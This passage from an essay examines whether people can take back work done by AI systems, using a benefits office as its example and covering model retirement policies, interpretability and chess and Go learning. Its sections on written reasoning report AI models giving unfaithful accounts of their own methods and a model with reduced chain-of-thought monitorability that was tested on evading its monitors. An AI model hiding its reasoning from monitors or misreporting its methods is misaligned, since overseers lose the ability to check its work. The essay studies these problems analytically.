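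The model found and saved this method itself, but the method is far from an AI-originated practice, because a programmer could read it, run it without the model and explain it to a colleague. If everything the benefits system had learned were in notes like this, handing the work back would be much easier.

Some notes are less helpful, such as an instruction to treat a group of claims "as usual", which depends on whatever the model usually does. Notes can also disappear. *Agentic Context Engineering*, another 2025 study, by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, describes a model that rewrote all its notes as it worked. In a single step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had achieved without notes. Keeping dated copies of the notes would have guarded against this with almost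 no extra work.

Where the text is stored also matters. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for a feature that stored customers' reusable prompts (saved instructions for a model), and told customers to move them into their own software. An office can do this easily if it knows the instructions exist.

#### Conventions among agents

When several agents work together, they may develop habits that nobody gave them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). The standard version used 24 agents, all running on the same language model. At each step, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list of ten letters, which was shuffled every time. If their choices matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent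 could see its own last five rounds, including its partners' choices. Its instructions did not mention a larger group, and there was no reward for agreement across the group.

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with four models, and the agents came to agree on a single letter with each one. With three of the four, the agents had a shared convention by the fifteenth round of play across the population. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

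Some letters won more often than others, and the cause was hard to find by examining agents one at a time. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, statistically no different from chance, so testing a single agent with no history would have shown no preference. By the third turn they chose M 56.3% of the time, because their responses to earlier rounds favored it. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 84.8% of cases, while one that had played Q and then M, and failed both times, went back to Q in only 45.1%. Successful rounds then reinforced the more popular letter until the whole group used it.

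Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the letter the group had rejected. In one model, a committed minority of 2%, about one agent in 48, was enough to overturn the weaker of the two conventions. In another, it could take 67%.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training text and reproduced its known outcome. They also thought it trivial that an agent would repeat a letter that had just worked. If the models were only repeating what they had read, the conventions would fail the origin condition.

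Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that repeating a successful letter could prevent wider agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters. They also asked each model they tested, five times, whether it was playing against one opponent or a population. The models always answered that it was one opponent, so they don't seem to have been following a remembered script for a population. Groups running on Llama 3.1 also sometimes abandoned an established convention without any committed agents, and advice to stick with a successful choice would not explain that. The reply is convincing about how a particular letter wins, but less so about the general readiness to coordinate, which the models could well have absorbed from human writing.

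Even on the most favourable reading, these conventions meet only the origin condition. Anybody can choose the letter M, people have played similar games in laboratories, and one line of text records the outcome. The experiment does add evidence that a group of agents can have a tendency that no single agent shows when tested alone. In the benefits office, an agent that reads medical reports and another that checks wages might come to use the code "B2" for claims that should wait until a related claim is settled. Staff could work out its meaning from enough messages, but if they copied one agent without the other agents and their memories, they might lose the convention. The favoured letters also differed from model to model, so a new set of agents with empty memories might settle on something else. Flint Ashery and colleagues did not test groups that mixed several models, which an office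 would have if it replaced its agents a few at a time.

### The objection that nothing is lost

One objection is that worrying about the loss of AI-run work is a mistake, because such work is less likely to be lost than any human craft. People retire and forget, whereas an office that has an AI's weights can copy the file as often as it likes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic work supports this objection. In their model, some knowledge stays with the local manager who has it, while other knowledge can pass to head office. They argue that AI makes more knowledge transferable, because firms can store, copy and recombine databases and weights at negligible marginal cost.

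The objection is right about the machine's skill, which is not lost while a working copy exists for people to study. But head office can own a model and profit from it even if nobody there can do what it does. If the benefits office keeps a perfect copy of its system, it can restart the system after a breakdown, but the copy does not give it any more officers who can decide a claim.

A copy made today will also keep applying this year's practice after the law, the employers and the forms have changed, unless somebody adjusts it. The weights are only part of the system the office was using, which also included saved notes, connections to other databases and the machines to run it all.

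The more immediate difficulty is access, because an office that rents a model does not have its weights. Under Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company will keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This protects against permanent loss, but outsiders currently cannot check that a company still holds a particular model's weights. The commitment also helps little if the office needs its work back because the supplier has gone out of business.

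Keeping a model is also different from letting customers use it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which remains available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. But *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

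OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It can retire a model faster if safety or compliance requires it. Some customers may be able to arrange access after the shutdown date, but the published policy contains no general commitment to keep retired weights.

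OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, together with the model they are based on. This rule may matter more to the benefits office. If such training taught the office's system to sort claims, what it learned would be in the fine-tuned version. Anthropic's promise covers models that it has released or uses extensively itself, with no mention of versions made for a single customer.

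A campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). One supporter proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. He did not ask for the training data or the company's internal tools, and compared this to wanting the finished dish without the recipe. The weights might be enough for an office that needs to keep its payments going. People who want to learn how to do the work would probably want the training data and tools as well, but even those would show how engineers trained the model rather than how it decides a claim.

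Under Google's arrangement, an office could lose the practice it relied on without noticing. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a list compiled from the developers' own pages, gives 1 December 2026 as the date from which requests for two Gemini 2.5 models go automatically to newer ones. A customer's software keeps working, but the answers may change. An office that runs an openly released model on its own machines avoids these access problems, but its staff are no closer to being able to do the work themselves.

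### Orderly withdrawal and sudden loss

How much people can learn from the system also depends on how its work ends. In an orderly withdrawal, the system keeps running while people take over. Officers can decide the same claims alongside it and investigate every difference. They can also keep testing it with invented claims, and take back the simple claims first while the system continues with the rest. In another comment on Schliesser's post, SusanC notes that people who find odd behaviour in a language model can write related test questions to explore it. They can do this only while they still have access to the model.

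After a sudden loss, the office has the decisions, the logs and perhaps the notes. Staff can see that the system held a claim for nine days, but they can't find out what would have made it release the claim on the second day. Schliesser compares this with air accidents, where investigators work back to a cause from flight recorders and reassembled wreckage. He points out that language models have no equivalent recorder, so even when people can see how an output contributed to a failure, they may be unable to tell what inside the model produced it. The office would be worse off than the people who rebuilt Fogbank, who at least knew that people had once made the material. If the function does require the AI's practice, this is the situation where handing it back is most likely to be harder than rebuilding a lapsed program.

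OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT both abruptly and with notice. It removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice the next time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. OpenAI then announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and explained that some users had needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model. These users still had other models to turn to and no legal duty to produce a correct decision by a deadline. A benefits office would have much more to lose from an abrupt removal, and it could not count on the supplier to reverse it.

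Notice that a model will be withdrawn does not by itself prepare people to take over its work. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise customers to use the notice period to test a replacement model. An office that follows this advice will spend the old system's last months making sure that another machine can do the job, and its officers may learn nothing. Six months' notice is also short compared with the five years a new weapons designer needed to become useful, though it may be long enough to collect examples that officers can study later.

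The reason for taking the work back can make an orderly withdrawal less likely. If a court objects to the lack of human decisions, it can set a deadline a year away and let the system run until then. If the supplier discovers that the system is dangerous, that is a reason both to return the work to people and to switch the system off at once. If only the system's decisions are dangerous, the office could stop it from making payments and still let staff run it on invented claims. If running the system at all is unsafe, the office has to start from whatever the office had already learned.

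## Whether the practice can be got out of the system and written down

Premise 3 of the argument is that people cannot get the practice out of the system. An office whose system is still running can ask it how it decides claims, read the reasoning it writes as it works, or have engineers examine the model's internal calculations. The people who build these models find all of this difficult. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

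### Asking the system

Asking the system takes almost no effort, but it works only if the answer is a *faithful explanation*, meaning an account of a decision that matches the process that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the sum 36 + 59 and traced the internal steps that led to its answer, 95.

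The model ran two calculations in parallel. One was approximate and combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with last digits, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. When they traced this longer exchange, they found the same approximate and last-digit steps as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, while its own method of adding emerged from training without anyone specifying it.

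A director who asks the benefits system for a handover manual could get the same kind of answer. The system may produce the officers' old procedure, or one from a textbook on welfare administration, because the manuals in its training text look like that. The substitution would be hard to notice, because retired officers would recognise the procedure and probably approve of it, whereas a true account of the system's method might look like a mistake to them.

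The model's account of how it did the sum is false, but it still describes a good way to add, and anyone who carries the 1 will get 95. Two methods of deciding benefit claims may not agree like this. But if officers test the manual on old claims and rarely differ from the system, the office has a method it can use, even though the manual doesn't record the AI's practice. That result would weaken premise 5, the claim that only the AI's practice will do, but would not affect premise 3.

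Models can also report something true about how they decide. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini decision rules that nobody could have guessed. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

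score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Each a is the option's value on one attribute, and each w is the importance the character attaches to that attribute. (The w's are sometimes called weights, but they are not the weights inside the model.) Plunkett and colleagues drew the w's at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the importance values. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the models how much importance they were giving each attribute.

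The values the models reported correlated with the values their choices revealed at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Before the training on choices, the models scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result. Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations also rose for preferences that nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation found for people reporting on their own choices is about 0.80.

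These results are good evidence that self-reports have some value, but a manual needs to be more accurate than they were. A correlation of 0.74 means that the reports account for about 55% of the variation in the real values. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were looking inward or had picked up, along with each preference, a tendency to describe it correctly. They also tested only decisions that involve weighing a few attributes. The sum that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed was not a decision of that kind, and neither is choosing the order in which to handle several hundred claims.

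The researchers' way of checking the reports may be more useful to the benefits office than the reports. They gave the model 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate from its answers the importance values it was actually using. The office could do the same with invented claims, without asking the system to explain anything.

This method depends on analysts knowing which attributes to include. If the system responds to an unlisted one, such as whether an applicant's colleagues have claims open, the estimates will miss its effect or attribute it to something else. A self-report might include the missing attribute. Staff could then change only that detail in a set of invented claims and see whether the decisions changed, so a self-report can be useful for finding attributes to test even if nobody would trust it to be accurate.

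### Reading its written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This would be a convenient record for the office because it is in ordinary language, concerns real claims, and, if the office has saved it, remains available after the supplier switches the model off.

A model's written reasoning is a reliable record of its method only to the extent that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by altering the reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answer changed. If a model reaches the same conclusion after an essential step has been corrupted, it was probably not relying on that step. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in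 others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

That was before developers began training models to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of these reasoning models, describes earlier work that found them substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though it used only one kind of hint. The paper also reports a less encouraging result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but mentioned fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

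If the benefits system's written reasoning has the same gap, it would leave out what helps the system decide correctly, which is what somebody writing a manual needs to know. The gap would be less of a problem for somebody auditing the system for bad influences, since the text would mention most of them. However, one model's behaviour on logic puzzles is weak evidence about an office, and a hint planted by an experimenter differs from a habit that a system has developed over years of work.

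Monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, is also getting worse in the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol had and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The more detailed model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

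Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and a system that decides disability claims has no such instruction. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides its reasoning in apparently unrelated text. Even so, the more control a model has over what it writes, the further that text can depart from how it reaches its answers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now stresses the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

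An office could reasonably use saved reasoning as a source of examples. Staff might read a few hundred explanations of why the system held a claim, find a pattern no one had suspected, and test it on new claims. But they could not assume that a factor missing from the explanations was unimportant.

### Examining the model from inside

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, without relying on the model's own account. Lindsey and colleagues used it to discover that the explanation of the sum was wrong. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", components that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". For a given input, they graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed or replaced some of the features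 in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they had predicted from the graph.

One of their examples is closer to a benefits officer's work than addition is. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. Inside the model, the features for pregnancy and high blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy which was not in the question, and these led to the suggestion. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other candidate diagnosis.

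A doctor could follow that account and learn from it. But it was a textbook case, and medical students already learn the reasoning it revealed. In a similar example about a man with possible heart failure, it was unclear from the graph whether the model was really comparing two diagnoses.

A graph falls far short of a manual because it covers only one input, and a manual has to cover every claim that might arrive. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also does not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one part of the text to another. If the benefits system reads several claims together and decides one in the light of the others, much of its practice may lie in those patterns.

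A manual must also state when to use each step. The last-digit step from 36 + 59 was also active in unexpected places, including a table of astronomical measurements and a list of academic references, where the model was working out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Lindsey and colleagues showed that the model used the step in these places, but they left to future research how it recognises that such a text calls for addition and how it works out what to add.

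More recent work helps to explain which parts of a model's processing it can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from an average:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

Here h_layer is the list of numbers that represents the model's state partway through its calculation, and h_final is the state from which it chooses its next word. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_layer shifts h_final, and E means the average over many positions in a thousand texts. Applying J to the model's state at any point gives a ranked list of words that this state would, on average, make the model more likely to say, immediately or later. The word "nine" showed up this way while the model was silently working out 3² − 2 and copying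 an unrelated sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues then divided the model's internal representation of a concept into the part that the lens captures and the remainder. The captured part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, yet it controlled nearly all of what the model could report. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and replaced its choice with another. Replacing only the captured part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the remainder.

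The 93% is a share of variance, so it can't be read as the share of a practice that the model is unable to describe. But another of their experiments shows how a model can use information without having it ready to report. They gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the lens showed no sign of the word "adjective". That word appeared only when they asked which part of speech was coming.

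The benefits system could similarly respond to some feature of a claim for years and report it only when an officer asks about that feature. Officers will tend to ask about things that already have a heading in the old manual. A grouping that the system devised itself may have no name, and the basic version of the lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases, but these still require an existing phrase for the concept.

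The lens is probably more useful for checking a manual than for writing one. If the system's stated reason for approving a payment is a medical report, engineers can suppress the relevant concept and see whether the decision changes. They need the model's weights to do this, so an office that rents the model would depend on the supplier.

### Whether a correct record would be enough

Even if one of these methods gave the office a correct account of how the system decides claims, officers might not be able to take over the work with that document alone. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, gives a reason for this doubt in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), where he discusses people taking over software from other people. He argues that the main product of programming is the understanding its programmers build up, which he calls their theory of the program, and that the code and its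 documentation are secondary.

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In Naur's view, a programmer's theory goes beyond any documentation in three ways. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the world it deals with, say why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program when the world changes. That last ability depends on recognising that a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought rules could not capture this kind of recognition, just as they could not capture how people recognise a face or a tune.

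His main example is a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a machine. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group received the complete code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first group. Even though the notes discussed the compiler's structure at length, in several major cases the second group proposed additions that would have bypassed that structure and ruined its simplicity. The first group spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the second group's compiler without such advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

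Naur described a program as dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. It may still run and produce useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He held that reviving the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

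The benefits office could run into this soon after taking the work back. Suppose its new manual accurately records that the system held certain claims for nine days, but not why. Officers can follow that rule without knowing the reason. But if the legislature then gives employers longer to send in payslips, the officers won't know whether to extend the nine days. They should if the system was waiting for payslips, but not if it was waiting for a hospital's weekly report.

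Naur's conclusion is stronger than his evidence. He relied on a few cases from his own experience or that of people he knew, and the second group did produce the compiler it wanted. The programmers who took over from that group lost the ability to change the program well, but the program kept working. He also admitted that almost nobody has to revive a program from documents alone, because new programmers usually know something of the original team's thinking. The officers would have a comparable advantage, since they may understand disability, employment and benefits law well without understanding the system.

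"Revival" is the wrong word for an AI-originated practice, because there may never have been a theory of it to revive. In Naur's cases, the second group could learn from people who had the theory. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 but gave a false account of how it did so, so for that small task it had the skill without the theory. If the benefits system is like this, neither the system nor any person has ever been able to explain why the practice works, and the officers would have to develop the first theory of it. On Naur's reasoning, they might do better to spend that effort on a method of their own.

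### Software that an AI wrote

Ordinary software is the easiest kind of AI work to get out of a system, because the result is text that programmers can read. This makes it a good place to look for Naur's problem without having to interpret weights. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a very large example. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

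Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's existing patterns in Rust, and the discussion produced a written porting guide. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. Two other copies checked each file for errors, seeing the changes but not the reasoning behind them. Bun's tests, which contain over a million individual checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version unchanged. He merged the new code only after it passed all of them on every platform.

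Nobody could read a million new lines closely in that time, so Sumner read much of the new code beside the old and otherwise made sure that the reviewing copies were catching errors and enforcing the guide. He claims that "anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code." He had told the model to keep the old structure partly so that his team could still maintain the program.

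The errors that got through suggest that knowing the Zig version can also mislead a programmer. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before the translation and then stopped working), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction to add a file to a list sat inside a safety check. Zig always runs an instruction placed there, but Rust removes the equivalent check from released versions, along with any instruction inside it, so the file was no longer added. A programmer who relied on knowing the Zig version would have misread that line.

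Another regression reached users even though the model had accurately recorded its cause. The model had left a temporary value in place and noted in a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. The temporary value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the model looking good. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found signs that it was already using the new version of Bun, as Sumner had said. That supports the claim that the software works well enough to ship, but how well the team understands it is still Sumner's own judgement. A better test, as in Naur's compiler story, would be to ask the programmers to design a substantial change and see whether they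 build on the existing structure or work around it.

People designed Bun and the AI translated it, so it is not an AI-originated practice. The team's theory survived because the team stayed and the structure did not change, as Naur would predict. If a model had designed Bun from nothing and the team had only run the tests, the program might work equally well but be dead, in Naur's sense, from its first day. The programmers would have all the code but no experienced colleague to correct them. They could question the model, which is more than Naur's later programmers could do with the original authors, but its answers might have the same fault as the explanation of the sum.

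The port gives some reason to think Naur's pessimism is out of date. The reviewing copies found serious errors in code they had not written, without having the author's reasoning. People who inherit an unfamiliar program can now have this kind of help for as long as they want it. They will still have to build their own theory of the program, but they may make fewer bad changes while they do.

### Where premise 3 holds

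Premise 3 is false for some kinds of practice and largely true for others, at least with the methods available in 2026.

| Kind of practice | Can people get it out? | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Saved instructions and ordinary software | Yes | The reasons behind it, which they need when something changes |
| Weighing a few known factors | Mostly, by testing the system with invented claims | Any factor that nobody thought to vary |
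| Steps the system writes out as it works | Partly | Influences that the text leaves out |
| Codes and habits shared among several agents | Often, from their messages | The way the habit arose, and what would change it |
| Thousands of interacting signals in the weights | Only in fragments | Most of the method |

The benefits system probably contains several of these at once. A formula with a few factors might reproduce its decisions on nineteen claims out of twenty. The office could then put most of the practice into a short manual, and premise 3 would remain true only of the other one in twenty. Those claims might still matter a good deal, because they are likely to include the unusual ones, where applicants most need a careful decision.

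Better interpretability research could make premise 3 false even for thousands of interacting signals, but the full account would still be far too long for an officer to use.

Making the table also requires the system to be still running. If the system were lost suddenly, staff would have to estimate how much each factor mattered from the log of past claims. If two factors nearly always occurred together, staff may never be able to tell from the log which of them the system was using.

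## Whether people can learn a practice that a machine worked out

According to premise 4, people could not carry out the AI system's practice even if they extracted it from the system. Officers might never learn the practice, or they might learn it but work too slowly for it to be practical, taking, for example, a week for each claim.

Most of the evidence on learning comes from board games, where programs have beaten the best human players for years and it is easy to check whether a pupil has improved.

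### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and taught some of them to four grandmasters. They concluded that this knowledge was "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

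Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position they used, Schut and colleagues took the line of play that the search preferred and some lines that it rated as worse. They recorded the network's internal numbers after every move of each line and looked for a list of numbers v that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

z⁺ₜ is the network's internal state after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its state at the same point in a worse line. Multiplying each number in the state by the matching entry in v and adding the results measures how strongly a concept is present. The inequality therefore requires v to represent something that AlphaZero's chosen plan has more of at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. Many lists v would satisfy it, so they chose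 the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They treated each list found this way as a candidate concept.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates in two stages. The first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the finished program less than a fifth of the time. They trained this version on positions that illustrated the concept, tested it on positions it had not seen, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than patterns from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving less than 2% of the original set.

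The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and tried to find the best continuation. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
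|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small to me, because eight rises, three ties and two falls, all in whole puzzles, can't give a standard error across concepts of less than about 0.3. The gain is still probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published error suggests.

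The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although Schut and colleagues had made that comparison with the neural network. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. Each grandmaster also worked on different concepts, so we can't tell whether a player who improved more was a better learner or had easier concepts. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

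The grandmasters improved just from looking at examples, without anyone putting the concepts into words for them. In one puzzle, most strong players would continue attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues tried to describe some of the concepts, but warned that their descriptions might not capture them fully. A new officer in the old benefits office learned in much the same way as the grandmasters, by sitting beside an experienced one. An AI system that cannot explain its practice may therefore still be able to teach some of it.

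### Reasons or copied moves

Four players solving about a hundred puzzles can show only that such learning is possible. Go provides far more data. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They had KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, choose its own move in every position, and then scored the human's move:

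decision quality = 100 − (W_AI − W_human)

W_AI is KataGo's estimate of the percentage chance of winning after its own move, and W_human is its estimate after the player's move. If W_AI is 55% and W_human is 52%, the player's move scores 97.

Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their records. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first departed from earlier games at move 10 scored 50.

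Go players' decision quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017. They also began to depart from known sequences earlier, and their new moves got better. Before 2016, a novel move was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game, and afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse.

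Players could have achieved some of this by memorising what the programs did. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves agree with those of such a program. Shin and colleagues checked for memorisation in five ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's, and the quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016.
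- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, so players could hardly have memorised the answer.
- Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line.
- Novel moves came earlier even when they differed from the move KataGo would have made.
- Adding 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the earlier records hardly changed the trend in novelty.

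Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the only explanation. I find this convincing if memorisation means reciting whole sequences. But a player who had copied a good pattern for one corner of the board could use it in an otherwise new game, and could pass all five tests that way. None of the tests required players to explain why a move was good. The players have clearly gained a skill they can use in unfamiliar positions, which is more than copying, but an officer who has to defend a decision before an appeal tribunal also needs reasons.

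Shin and colleagues leave open whether the programs caused the improvement. Other evidence suggests that they did, and that access to a program mattered more than having seen one play. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also measured the quality of professional moves. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the study found little change until a free program became available in early 2017, nearly a year after AlphaGo's match. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

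The same review describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues, in which Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Army service might have affected their play in other ways, but the comparison weakens the argument that professionals would have improved without the programs.

None of this has brought people close to the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which covers human games up to 2024, describes the programs as ubiquitous in serious study. It also gives Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' scores. No human has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. That gap implies the best human would win about one game in 1,600. The figure is rough, because a program this strong can only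 be rated against other programs. Still, professionals have evidently learned a good deal from the machine's practice but are nowhere near able to carry it out.

### When somebody can say what to look for

Outside games, researchers have had some success turning a model's ability into instructions. Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but neural networks can. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to do this and used it to generate ideas about what the difference might be.

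They made images that highlighted the parts of each photograph that influenced the network, and altered other photographs until the network classified them as more strongly male or female. The "male" versions seemed to have more prominent blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From these impressions they wrote 14 specific hypotheses. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again on 400 more. Male eyes had longer vessels with more branches and junctions, vessels that covered more of one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

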